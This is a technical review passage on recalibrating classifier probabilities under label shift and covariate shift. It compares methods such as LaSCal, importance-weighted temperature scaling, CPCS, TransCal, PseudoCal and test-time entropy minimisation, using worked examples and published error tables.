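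### Comparison with source calibration

The main comparison covers Amazon, iWildCam and the two CIFAR image sets, with four models on each. In the CIFAR source data, the rarest class had a tenth as many images as the most common. All classes were equally common in every target set. The table shows the classwise error, calculated by summing squared gaps over classes, multiplying by 100 and averaging over the four models. Popordanoska and colleagues call this an L2 error but appear not to take the square root, since the figures are lower than the L1 errors of the same models.

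| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Source temperature scaling | EM with bias-corrected scaling | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

Temperature scaling on source data alone gives 96% of LaSCal's improvement on CIFAR-10 and 83% on Amazon. EM with bias-corrected scaling did slightly better than LaSCal on both datasets. The paper describes the EM baseline both as label-shift adaptation and as calibration on the source distribution, so it is not entirely clear whether the scored probabilities include prior correction.

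On iWildCam, source scaling gives only 44% of LaSCal's improvement, and the EM baseline is no better than the raw probabilities. However, TransCal, a method designed for covariate shift, averaged 14.67 there, about the same as LaSCal. LaSCal's advantage over source scaling may therefore come from using target data at all rather than from its label-shift formula.

The comparison also favours LaSCal because it minimises an estimate of the same error shown in the table, while temperature scaling minimises log loss. The published tables include accuracies and calibration errors but no Brier scores or log losses.

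Popordanoska and colleagues repeated the Amazon and iWildCam tests with reviewers and camera locations that were absent from the source data, so the inputs changed along with the class frequencies. LaSCal still had a lower average calibration error than source temperature scaling, at 3.18 versus 6.56 on Amazon and 14.41 versus 17.54 on iWildCam. Source-fitted isotonic regression had a much lower average on iWildCam, 6.86, although one of its four results was 4.85 with a standard deviation of 4.90.

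All of these calibration tests have balanced targets. When the source is balanced and a few classes dominate the target, the experiments test only the estimate of calibration error. The estimate remained fairly accurate. For example, it was 12.13 against a true value of 10.77 for a CIFAR-10 network when the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest.

### The large gain on CIFAR-100

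LaSCal's most impressive result is on CIFAR-100, where its error is about a fifth of source scaling's. Popordanoska and colleagues note that its temperatures there were considerably higher than those of related methods, and suggest that the optimisation process caused this. A high temperature moves all 100 class probabilities towards 0.01. If every class makes up 1% of the target, probabilities close to 0.01 are nearly calibrated for each class separately, even though they barely differ from one image to another.

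This is the constant-forecast problem again, and earlier experiments show how large its effect can be. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) divided the logits of several networks by 1,000. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, this reduced the classwise error from 0.416 to 0.0008, while the best real calibrator reached only 0.186. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with unequal class frequencies, the same division raised the error from 0.019 to 0.331. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a related weakness of ECE, which is small when many of the predicted probabilities are small, even if the true rates are many times higher.

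LaSCal's equal-mass bins complicate the comparison. Near-uniform forecasts still rank the images, so each class's top bin collects the images most likely to belong to it. The class is more common than 1% in that bin, so the error does not fall to zero. But the case-by-case formula also penalises confident forecasts, because each bin holds 6.7% of the images and each class only 1%. A perfect classifier would score 1% of the images near 1 for a given class and the rest near 0. The top bin would mix the two groups, and the class would make up 15% of it.

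Under the formula as printed, this perfect classifier would have an error of about 85 on the table's scale, and forecasts near 0.01 with the same ranking would have an error of about 14. If a weaker classifier put only 70% of each class's images in the top bin, near-uniform forecasts would have an error of about 6.4, close to LaSCal's 5.87.

The published results fit this explanation. An uncalibrated ResNet-110 with 66% accuracy on balanced CIFAR-100 has a reported error of 76. Even if it had been completely certain of every answer, its true squared calibration error would have been about 12, so most of the 76 must come from the spread of scores within bins. LaSCal's error also rises with the network's accuracy, from 5.6 at 45% accuracy to 7.6 at 62%. Near-uniform forecasts would show the same pattern, since a better classifier puts more of each class's images in the top bin.

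Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes from making the forecasts less informative, though this is an inference, not a published finding. The high temperatures may minimize LaSCal's objective rather than result from a failure to find the minimum. Measuring log loss would settle the question, because uniform forecasts over 100 classes have a log loss of 4.61, while the ResNet-110 in *Intra Order-preserving Functions* had 1.09 after ordinary temperature scaling.

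The same reasoning casts some doubt on the results for two of the other datasets. A perfect classifier would have an error of about 25 on iWildCam's 20 balanced classes and about 17 on CIFAR-10, both higher than the uncalibrated averages in the table. The Amazon results are the easiest of the four to interpret, because each class makes up 20% of the target and fills exactly three bins, so a perfect classifier would have an error near 0.

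### A reversal on Amazon reviews

For DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, the order of LaSCal and EM on Amazon depends on which calibration error is used.

| Method | Classwise error (squared gaps) | Top-label error (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 17.82 | 19.05 |
| Source temperature scaling | 5.21 | 3.47 |
| EM with bias-corrected scaling | 2.13 | 3.48 |
| LaSCal | 2.72 | 2.78 |

The two methods' parameters probably explain these results. Bias-corrected scaling has an intercept for each star rating, so it can lower the probability of five stars and raise that of two stars, which improves the classwise error. LaSCal can only make the model more or less confident overall, which is often enough for the top-label error because that error ignores the probabilities of the other ratings. EM did no better than source temperature scaling on the top-label error, despite its much lower classwise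 error.

The better method here depends on the use. The EM baseline is the better choice for a shop that looks for one-star reviews by setting a threshold on their probability, because this requires good classwise calibration. Someone who wants to know how often the predicted rating is right needs good top-label calibration, and LaSCal has the lower top-label error.

However, the second preference is weak. Popordanoska and colleagues also adapt their estimator to the top label by weighting the source cases that the model classified correctly. With this version and squared gaps, DistilRoBERTa's top-label error was 0.42 for LaSCal and 0.43 for EM, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Averaged over the four Amazon models, the error was 0.41 for LaSCal and 0.49 for EM, compared with 2.23 for source temperature scaling and 11.42 for the raw probabilities.

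## Correcting for changed inputs by weighting source examples

When only the inputs have changed, labelled source cases can again stand in for the missing target labels, but each case's weight depends on its input instead of its class. A source case gets more weight when similar inputs are more common in the target domain.

### The weighting identity

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss on a single case, such as the squared error (f(x) − y)². Its average in the target domain is

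E_Q[ℓ] = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) · Q(y | x) · Q(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. Under covariate shift, Q(y | x) equals P(y | x). If every input that occurs in the target domain can also occur in the source domain, Q(x) equals w(x) · P(x), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the importance weight of input x. Substituting both gives

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) · P(y | x) · w(x) · P(x) = E_P[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)].

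The weighted source loss can be computed without target labels. With exact weights and unlimited source data, minimizing it gives the same calibrator as minimizing the loss on labeled target data.

In the second example population, groups A and B have positive rates of 0.9 and 0.5, but every case has a score of 0.7. Group B's share rises from 50% to 75% in the target domain, which lowers the true rate at that score to 0.6. The weights are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for group A and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for group B. Among 100 source cases, 45 positives come from group A and 25 from group B, so the weighted rate is

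(45 × 0.5 + 25 × 1.5)/(50 × 0.5 + 50 × 1.5) = 60/100 = 0.6.

Weighted temperature scaling would therefore set T to 2.09, which changes a predicted probability of 0.7 to 0.6, while ordinary temperature scaling would leave T at 1. Weighting corrects only the average at each score, so it still gives both groups the same probability.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. The effective sample size is 100²/(50 × 0.5² + 50 × 1.5²) = 80, so these 100 source cases are about as informative as 80 labelled target cases. The standard error of the rate is about 5.5 percentage points.

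*Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows the same correction with estimated weights in a simulated covariate shift. A random forest's ECE on the target domain was 0.023 before calibration, 0.047 after calibration on source data, and 0.017 after calibration on weighted source data. The simulation used 7,840 source cases for calibration and 2,000 inputs from each domain to estimate the weights, which is more data than many applications have.

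### What happens when the domains barely overlap

For weights that average 1, the effective sample size is n/(1 + Var(w)), where n is the number of source cases. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, show that 1 + Var(w) is a measure of how far apart the two input distributions are:

1 + Var(w) = Σ Q(x)²/P(x).

This sum is 1.25 in the example. If group B stays at 75% of the target domain, the sum grows quickly as group B becomes rarer in the source domain.

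| Group B's share of the source | Weight of a group B case | Effective size of 1,000 source cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 800 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 176 |
| 1% | 75 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 750 | 2 |

In the last row, a single case from group B would almost entirely determine the result. About 37% of such samples would contain no group B cases, so all the weights would be equal and the formula would return a misleading 1,000.

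The effective sample size falls faster when many features shift at once. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and each has a target mean half a standard deviation above its source mean. With 10,000 source cases, the effective sample size is about 7,800 for one feature and 67 for 20 features.

### Getting the weights from a domain classifier

Nobody knows w(x) in practice, but a domain classifier can provide an estimate. If c(x) is its probability that input x came from the target sample, Bayes' rule gives

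w(x) = (n_source/n_target) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)),

where n_source and n_target are the numbers of inputs used to train it. In the example, with equal numbers from each domain, 60% of the group B inputs come from the target, which gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For group A the share is one third, which gives 0.5.

The domain classifier has to be calibrated too, because small errors in probabilities near 1 change the weights greatly. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, while 0.99 gives 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists this sensitivity as a weakness, along with the high variance of the weights when the source and target overlap little. It instead uses *kernel mean matching*, which chooses weights so that the average features of the weighted source sample match those of the target, without estimating either distribution.

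Estimated weights can be nearly as good as exact ones when the source and target inputs overlap. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tests this on prediction sets for robot movements, which should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Under the strongest shift tested, unweighted sets contained it 55.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% for sets based on exact weights and 90.9% for sets based on estimated weights.

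### Clipping and the choice of features

*Clipping* caps the weights at a chosen limit, which reduces variance but introduces bias. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source cases come from group B, each with a weight of 75. Exact weights give an unbiased estimate of the target rate, 0.60, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Clipping at 10 reduces the standard error to about 5 points but shifts the average estimate to 0.79. Clipping at 40 gives an average estimate of 0.65 with a standard error of 10 points, which is slightly less total error than without clipping. The best limit depends on the true rates in the two groups, so one cannot reliably choose it from source data and unlabelled target inputs when group B is this rare.

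Choosing features for the domain classifier involves a similar trade-off. Pampari and Ermon recommend the internal features of a neural network over raw inputs such as pixels, ideally from a network trained to make the two domains look alike, because the weights vary less when the feature distributions are closer together. But features that hide the difference between the domains can also hide the difference between cases with the same score but different true rates, which the weights need to correct the miscalibration. In the two-group example, if the score were the only feature, every case would have the same value, every weight would be 1 and the score would stay at 0.7.

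### Weighted Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Pampari and Ermon applied the identity to two existing calibrators by multiplying each source case's log loss by its weight before fitting the parameters. They first tested this with known weights, using pairs of CIFAR-10 classes whose ratio changed between the domains. When the ratio went from 1:4 to 4:1, temperature scaling fitted on source data had an ECE of 12.4 percentage points on the target data. Weighting reduced it to 3.0, close to the 2.7 achieved with target labels. The weights depended only on the class, so this was a test of label shift rather than covariate shift.

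In the same set-up, weighted calibration did worse than the raw probabilities when the weights contained enough random noise, and it could do worse than unweighted calibration when there were very few calibration cases.

They then estimated weights for 20 transfers between sets of object photographs or handwritten digits. The table averages their published results. The raw probabilities had an average ECE of 11.4 percentage points.

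| Calibrator | Fitted on source | Fitted on weighted source | Fitted on target labels | Weighting beat source-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 14.0 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 18 of 20 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.6 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 11 of 20 |

Weighting consistently helped Platt scaling, but it helped temperature scaling in only slightly more than half of cases. This is probably because multi-class Platt scaling has many parameters and fits the source data closely, which leaves more error for weighting to correct. With either calibrator, the weighted version had a higher ECE than the raw probabilities on 7 of the 20 transfers, a harm rate of 35%.

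### CPCS: minimising an upper bound

Estimated weights ŵ(x) differ from the true ones, and Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derive a bound that includes this difference. Their method later became known as CPCS. They start by splitting the target loss into two parts:

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[ŵ(x) · ℓ] + E_P[(w(x) − ŵ(x)) · ℓ].

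The first part can be computed. Standard inequalities limit the second part to half the average source loss plus half the average squared error of the weights. The error of the weights is limited in turn by the error of the domain classifier. The target Brier score can't be lower than the target calibration error, so for losses of at most 1,

target calibration error ≤ E_P[(ŵ(x) + ½) · ℓ] + (1 + U)⁴ · D.

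Here U is the largest possible weight, and D is the domain classifier's Brier score minus that of the best possible domain classifier. The bound is useful mainly as a guide to what to minimise. If U is 10, the factor in front of D is 14,641, so even a tiny error in the domain classifier makes the bound too loose to be a useful guarantee. If the weights have no upper limit, the bound doesn't apply. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory needs weights to be bounded or known exactly.

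CPCS minimises the two terms separately. It first trains the domain classifier and calibrates it with temperature scaling. It then chooses the main model's temperature to minimise the weighted Brier score, using ŵ(x) + ½ as the weight. The added ½ makes the weights more equal. In the two-group example, they become 1 and 2. This raises the effective sample size from 80 to 90, but the corrected score is 0.63 instead of 0.60 even if ŵ is exact.

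To keep U small, CPCS also learns new features by *adversarial training*. One part of the network is trained to tell the domains apart, and training adjusts the features until that part does poorly. The original classifier still assigns the label, and the new network supplies only the probability.

The table shows some of Park and colleagues' ECEs, in percentage points. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. In the last row, the source domain is camera photographs of office objects and the target domain is pictures from Amazon.

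| Source → target | Raw | Source temperature scaling | Weighting alone | Full CPCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone did worse than source temperature scaling in two of these rows and made almost no difference in the last. In that last row, aligned features without weights gave 21.4, so nearly all the improvement came from the features. The results also varied a lot between runs on the same data. From MNIST to SVHN, the standard deviation was 5.6 points, because nearly all source images had weights close to zero and the fit depended on the few with larger weights.

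### TransCal: reducing bias and variance

Wang, Long and colleagues introduced TransCal in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020). They noticed that methods for adapting a network to a new domain tend to raise both its accuracy and its ECE. TransCal recalibrates the adapted network by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest weighted ECE on held-out source data.

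Wang and colleagues apply the weighting identity directly to the ECE, although the identity holds only for losses that are averages over single cases. A correct estimate of the target ECE uses the weights to compute each bin's average prediction and observed rate, then takes the gap between the two. In the two-group example this gives |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.1, while multiplying the bin's source gap by an average weight would give 0.

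TransCal raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 to limit errors from very large weights. At λ = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at λ = 0 they are all equal. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.71 and 1.22, giving a corrected score of 0.65 and an effective sample size of 93. On one transfer between photograph collections, TransCal set λ to 0.53, which reduces a weight of 300 to about 21.

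TransCal chooses λ and the temperature together by minimizing the estimated error. This is questionable because a low estimate is not necessarily accurate. In the example, every λ has a matching temperature that makes the estimated error zero, so minimizing the estimate does not favor the correct value, λ = 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best exponent depends on unknowns including the severity of the shift, the accuracy of the weights and the amount of noise.

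To reduce variance, TransCal uses *control variates*, quantities whose true average is known. Exact weights average 1 over the source domain. If they average 1.2 in the sample and the weighted error tends to rise with the weights, the estimate is probably too high, so TransCal lowers it:

u* = u − [Cov(u, t)/Var(t)] · (t − τ),

where u is the estimated error, t is the sample average of the control variate and τ is its known average. TransCal applies a second correction of the same form to the model's source accuracy, which should equal its average confidence if it is calibrated there. On a transfer from simulated to real images, the two corrections cut the standard deviation of the resulting ECE from 5.7 to 1.2 points. One flaw is that raising weights to a power below 1 lowers their average, so 1 is no longer the right value of τ. The true average at λ = 0.5 is 0.97 in the example, but only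 0.58 if group B is 1% of the source.

The table gives average ECEs in percentage points for networks that had already been adapted to the target domain.

| Transfer | Raw | Source temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home objects | 26.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 19.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Simulated to real images | 30.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
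| Product reviews | 16.7 | 9.2 | — | 5.9 | 2.2 |

Apart from calibration with target labels, TransCal had the lowest error in every row. As with LaSCal, the comparison favours it somewhat, because it minimises an estimate of the reported error. Gong and colleagues calculated from the published Office-Home results that TransCal closed 25% of the gap between source-only and target-label calibration, while Pampari and Ermon's weighted temperature scaling widened it by 3%. These are the developers' own tests, and later comparisons include transfers on which both CPCS and TransCal do worse than no calibration.

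### Four reasons why weighting fails

A weighted calibrator can fail for any of the four reasons that Afrin and Shihab list. The two-group example can illustrate each of them.

| Cause | Change to the example | Weighted estimate | True target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional shift | Group B's rate falls to 0.3 in the target | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Missing overlap | A new group, with a rate of 0.1, makes up 20% of the target | 0.60 | 0.50 |
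| Wrong weights | The estimated weights are 0.25 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Small sample | There are only 25 source cases | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 0.60 |

More source data helps with the last problem, and often with the third, because the domain classifier also learns from source inputs. It doesn't help with conditional shift. In the last row, the standard error of 11 points is about as large as the 10-point error that weighting was meant to remove, so the raw score of 0.7 would have been about as good.

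The causes of a bad result are hard to tell apart without target labels, and may be even with them. *WATCH* (2025), which monitors deployed models for shifts, can raise an alarm either because P(y | x) has changed or because the weights are inaccurate. It notes that there has been little work on testing the accuracy of estimated weights. Afrin and Shihab first confirmed that their weighting code worked on artificial shifts, so they could attribute its failure on real tasks to missing overlap in the text features they used.

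When the source data lack inputs like those in the target, labelled data from other domains can help, because a wider mix of domains is more likely to contain such inputs. Gong and colleagues fitted a single temperature on labelled images from two additional Office-Home domains, without using target data. The average target ECE was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the raw probabilities, 10.5 for source-only calibration and 3.9 for calibration with target labels.

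### Recent alternatives to pure weighting

*Doubly robust* methods depend less on accurate weights because they add a preliminary model m(x) of the label given the input. They estimate the target rate as the average of m(x) over target inputs plus the weighted average of y − m(x) over source cases. In the two-group example, if the weights are correct but m(x) wrongly gives 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B, the target average is 0.65 and the correction is −0.05, so the estimate is 0.60. If m(x) were right, the correction would average zero whatever the weights, and the estimate would again be 0.60. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) studies a regression method in which the preliminary model cancels the leading error from estimating the weights.

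The strongest recent results for calibration come from a method that abandons weights altogether. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the true rate at a score s is the same in both domains if and only if

E_P[P(y | x) | s] = E_Q[P(y | x) | s].

In words, the cases with that score must have the same average true probability in the source and target domains. The two-group example violates this condition, with averages of 0.7 and 0.6. But the condition can hold even when the inputs change a great deal. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the input x is normally distributed and its mean moves from −0.5 to 0.5, which is one standard deviation. The score and the true rate depend only on the absolute value of x, so the calibration error doesn't change. Weighting would be harmless on average here, but it would reduce the effective sample size by 63% for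 no benefit.

The method trains a second output layer on source labels to estimate P(y | x). It sorts cases into bins by score, compares the average estimate for source and target cases in each bin, and adds the difference to the network's training loss. In the two-group example, this would penalise a network that gives everybody 0.7 and favour one that separates the groups.

Dong and colleagues trained three networks on two of the digit datasets at a time and tested them on the third. With SVHN as the target, the average ECE was 70% for the raw probabilities, 65% for TransCal, 32% for the new method and below 1% for calibration with target labels. With the other two targets, the new method's ECE was between 5% and 9%. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points.

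An ECE of 32% is still far too high for most uses. The method also depends on the second output layer being right about target inputs, and where the domains don't overlap, there are no source labels to check it against. Because the method works during training, someone who has only a finished model's probabilities can't use it.

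## Recalibrating from unlabelled target predictions alone

Importance weighting needs labelled source data, which someone who receives only a finished model may not have. For example, a hospital that buys a classifier may never see the patient records it was trained on. Several methods try to find a temperature using only the model and unlabelled inputs from the new domain.

### Why predicted labels cannot replace true ones

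Using the model's predicted classes in place of the missing labels fails because it treats every prediction as correct. Suppose a two-class model makes every prediction with confidence 0.9 but is right 70% of the time. Temperature scaling with true labels would give T = 2.59, which lowers the confidence to 0.7. With predicted labels, the fit would instead push T toward zero and every confidence toward 1.

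Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, tried fitting to predicted labels on nine transfers between image domains. In one, where the model was right 43.8% of the time, this raised the ECE from 20.4 to 56.2 percentage points. The new ECE equals the model's error rate, as it must if every confidence has become 1, and the two also match in the other eight transfers. Using only the more confident predictions as labels lowered the ECE by less than 2 points.

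Soft labels don't help either. If each prediction in the example counts as 90% right and 10% wrong, the log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9, so T stays at 1.

Correct and wrong predictions pull the temperature in opposite directions. If a is the model's accuracy, the log loss at temperature T is

L(T) = a · L_correct(T) + (1 − a) · L_wrong(T),

where the two terms on the right are the average losses among correct and wrong predictions. A low temperature reduces the first and a high temperature generally reduces the second. A substitute for the target labels must therefore include errors, in about the right number and at about the right confidence.

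Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, described this balance and proposed an early remedy. Their method counts each unlabelled case fully towards its predicted class and partly towards the others, with larger partial weights for cases near the decision boundary. It scales these weights so that the totals match the class frequencies. It assumes that the frequencies are known and the same in both domains, so it is unsuitable under label shift. In all 12 tests, which had no domain shift, its log loss was lower than that of the raw probabilities but higher than that of temperature scaling with labels.

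### PseudoCal: creating errors by mixing inputs

Hu and colleagues create the missing errors by altering the inputs. Their method, PseudoCal, has four steps:

1. Pair up target images that have different predicted classes.
2. Blend each pair pixel by pixel, x = 0.65 · x₁ + 0.35 · x₂, and label the blend with the predicted class of x₁, the dominant image.
3. Run the model on the blends. A prediction that differs from the label counts as an error.
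4. Fit a temperature to the blends in the usual way, then apply it to the original target images.

The method relies on the *cluster assumption* that inputs of the same class form dense groups and the boundaries between classes run through sparse regions. If so, the model is probably right about an image deep inside a group and more likely to be wrong about one near a boundary. Blending an image with a second one moves it towards another class. If the prediction stays the same, the image was probably far from the boundary, so the original prediction was probably correct.

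This correspondence is weak for individual images. In the nine transfers, 44 to 75% of correctly classified images produced blends that counted as correct, and 52 to 77% of misclassified images produced blends that counted as errors. These rates imply that the error rate was 4 to 19 percentage points higher for the blends than for the real images in every transfer. Even so, PseudoCal's ECE was between 1.5 and 8.4 points, probably because blending also lowers the model's confidence, and the temperature depends on how confidence compares with accuracy. *PseudoCal* (2023), an earlier version of the work, stated the requirement as a similar joint pattern of accuracy and confidence, which is stricter than a similar number of errors.

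Mixing ratios between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best. At 0.51, most blends count as errors, and the ECE was between 11 and 23 points. At 1, there is no blending, and the method just fits the predicted labels. Blending images with the same predicted class gave a higher ECE than no calibration in eight of the nine transfers.

Unlabelled data cannot show which ratio is right, so the value of 0.65 comes from experiments on photographs, drawings and street scenes. There is little reason to expect it to suit blends of patient records or texts.

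### PseudoCal's results and failures

The table gives Hu and colleagues' average ECEs in percentage points. For each row, six methods had already used unlabelled target images to adapt networks to the target domain.

| Benchmark | Raw | Source temperature scaling | CPCS | TransCal | PseudoCal | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 17.05 | 9.53 | 17.09 | 10.30 | 5.20 | 2.21 |
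| DomainNet | 12.60 | 9.23 | 8.76 | 17.72 | 2.81 | 1.25 |
| Office-31 | 11.28 | 10.28 | 15.43 | 7.04 | 5.16 | 2.47 |
| VisDA | 16.15 | 12.72 | 13.84 | 7.23 | 4.46 | 1.06 |

PseudoCal achieved 80% of the improvement possible with target labels on Office-Home and 86% on DomainNet. The two weighting methods gave inconsistent results. On DomainNet, TransCal cut the average ECE of networks from one adaptation method from 24.3 to 5.9 points but raised it from 8.2 to 23.5 for networks from another.

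The available proper scores support the result. For a vision transformer moved from clip art to sketches, PseudoCal lowered the log loss from 1.959 to 1.870, and recalibrating with target labels would have lowered it to 1.860. PseudoCal also helped when some source classes were missing from the target, an extreme change in class frequencies. In that setting, it lowered the average ECE on Office-Home from 14.8 to 6.2 points, compared with 11.1 for source temperature scaling. But PseudoCal still has the limits of temperature scaling under label shift.

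Across the four benchmarks, PseudoCal raised the average ECE in only two of the 72 combinations of adaptation method and target domain. In both, the target domain was Office-31's digital SLR photographs, on which the networks were already fairly well calibrated. ECE rose from 4.59 to 6.64 in one and from 6.17 to 7.92 in the other. Most of the 72 results are averages over several source domains, so PseudoCal could raise ECE in a larger share of single source-target pairs.

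PseudoCal also fails when the model is too inaccurate. Hu and colleagues tested one Office-Home network at several points in its training. At 11% accuracy, PseudoCal raised the ECE from 7.7 to 34.9 points, and at 37% accuracy it lowered it from 11.7 to 6.0. They put the minimum accuracy at about 15%. PseudoCal probably fails below that because a very poor model's predicted classes don't match the real groups in the data, so a prediction that stays the same after blending isn't evidence of a correct answer. Office-Home has 65 classes, and the 15% minimum doesn't apply to a two-class task, where guessing is right half the time.

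Some models above the limit improve only a little. PseudoCal reduced the ECE of a network with 22% accuracy on sketches of 1,000 kinds of object from 58.9 points to 47.8, while recalibrating with target labels would have reduced it to 5.9. Like every method without target labels, PseudoCal also can't detect changes in the labels that leave the inputs unchanged.

### Matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

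A second family of methods estimates the model's accuracy in the target domain, then picks the temperature that makes the average confidence equal to that estimate. The average confidence can be computed without labels, so only the accuracy has to be estimated.

*Average thresholded confidence* is a simple way to estimate target accuracy. If 80% of source predictions are correct, the threshold is the confidence that 80% of source cases exceed. If 65% of target cases exceed that threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 65%. The method needs labelled source data only to set the threshold, which developers could publish with the model.

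Matching average confidence to overall accuracy does not ensure calibration. As Gong and colleagues point out, the gap between the two is the ECE with a single bin. Suppose half of the target cases have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.9, while the other half have a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.5. The average confidence is 0.8 and the overall accuracy is 0.7. A temperature of 1.73 closes this gap by lowering the confidences to 0.78 and 0.62. Confidence is then 12 points too low in the first half and 12 points too high in the second, so the ECE rises from 10 to 12 points even though the accuracy estimate was exact.

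Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, estimate target accuracy bin by bin. They sort labelled source cases by confidence into 15 bins of equal size and measure the accuracy in each. To estimate accuracy in the corresponding target bins, they multiply each source bin's accuracy by the ratio of estimated overall target accuracy to overall source accuracy. They then choose the temperature that minimises the average gap between these estimates and the target confidences.

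This assumes that the shift reduces accuracy by the same factor at every level of confidence, which is not true in the example. If both confidences had been calibrated in the source domain, the method would estimate target accuracies of 0.79 and 0.61 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, and would choose almost the same temperature as before.

The table shows average ECEs with equal-mass bins, in percentage points, for networks from three adaptation methods.

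| Calibrator | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Source temperature scaling | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Bin matching, estimated accuracy | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Bin matching, true accuracy | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Temperature scaling on target labels | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The accuracy estimates were off by about 3 points on average. On DomainNet, replacing them with the true accuracy lowered ECE by only 1.4 points, and using target labels would have lowered it by another 4.5, which suggests that the common ratio was the bigger problem. The estimate mattered more on VisDA's transfer from simulated to real images, where ECE was 7.8 with the estimated accuracy, 2.3 with the true accuracy, and 2.0 with target labels.

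The method minimises an estimate of the error in the table, but it also improved the proper scores. With one adaptation method on Office-Home, the Brier score was 0.74 for the raw probabilities, 0.65 after source temperature scaling, 0.62 after bin matching and 0.61 with target labels. Source scaling alone therefore achieved three quarters of the improvement that bin matching did.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that networks usually remain more accurate on the source domain even after adaptation, so a calibrator fitted on source data leaves them overconfident on the target. For the same Office-Home networks, the average temperature was 1.87 when fitted on source data, 2.50 with bin matching and 2.86 when fitted on target labels.

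### Models that adapt their own weights

So far the model has stayed fixed while the calibrator was fitted. *Test-time adaptation* changes the model itself as unlabelled inputs arrive, usually to improve its accuracy. A well-known method, Tent, adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and does so to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

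where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. With two classes, the entropy is 0.50 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.20 at a confidence of 0.95, so lower entropy means more confident predictions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that Tent assumes confident predictions are usually correct.

Minimizing entropy has the same flaw as using predicted labels, because greater confidence always lowers the entropy, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Updating the weights can also correct some mistakes, so accuracy may rise, but nothing in the objective stops confidence from rising further.

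Minimising entropy can make a model more confident in its wrong predictions and worsen its calibration. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that it lowered entropy almost as much for wrong predictions (by 0.44 on average) as for correct ones (0.50). In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), confidence rose fastest on the most severely corrupted images. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that calibration error tripled while Tent adapted a network to noisy CIFAR-10 images. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that ECE tended to increase even as adapted models became more accurate than the original.

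One remedy is to change the objective. The alternative objective in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective* reduced entropy by only 0.25 for correct predictions and raised it by 0.14 for wrong ones. The energy-based objective in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* kept confidence stable, and calibration error fell as adaptation continued.

SICL, a method by Nam and colleagues, instead replaces the model's confidence. It makes 20 variants of each image by randomly changing the mean and spread of the network's early features, which mostly alters the image's style. The share of variants that keep the predicted class is the initial confidence. SICL then distorts the content in a similar way and multiplies the initial confidence by the share of distorted variants whose prediction changes. If 18 of 20 style variants keep the class and 16 of 20 content variants lose it,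 the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second factor lowers the confidence of predictions that don't depend on content, but it also sets the confidence to 0 when no content distortion changes the prediction, even if the prediction is correct.

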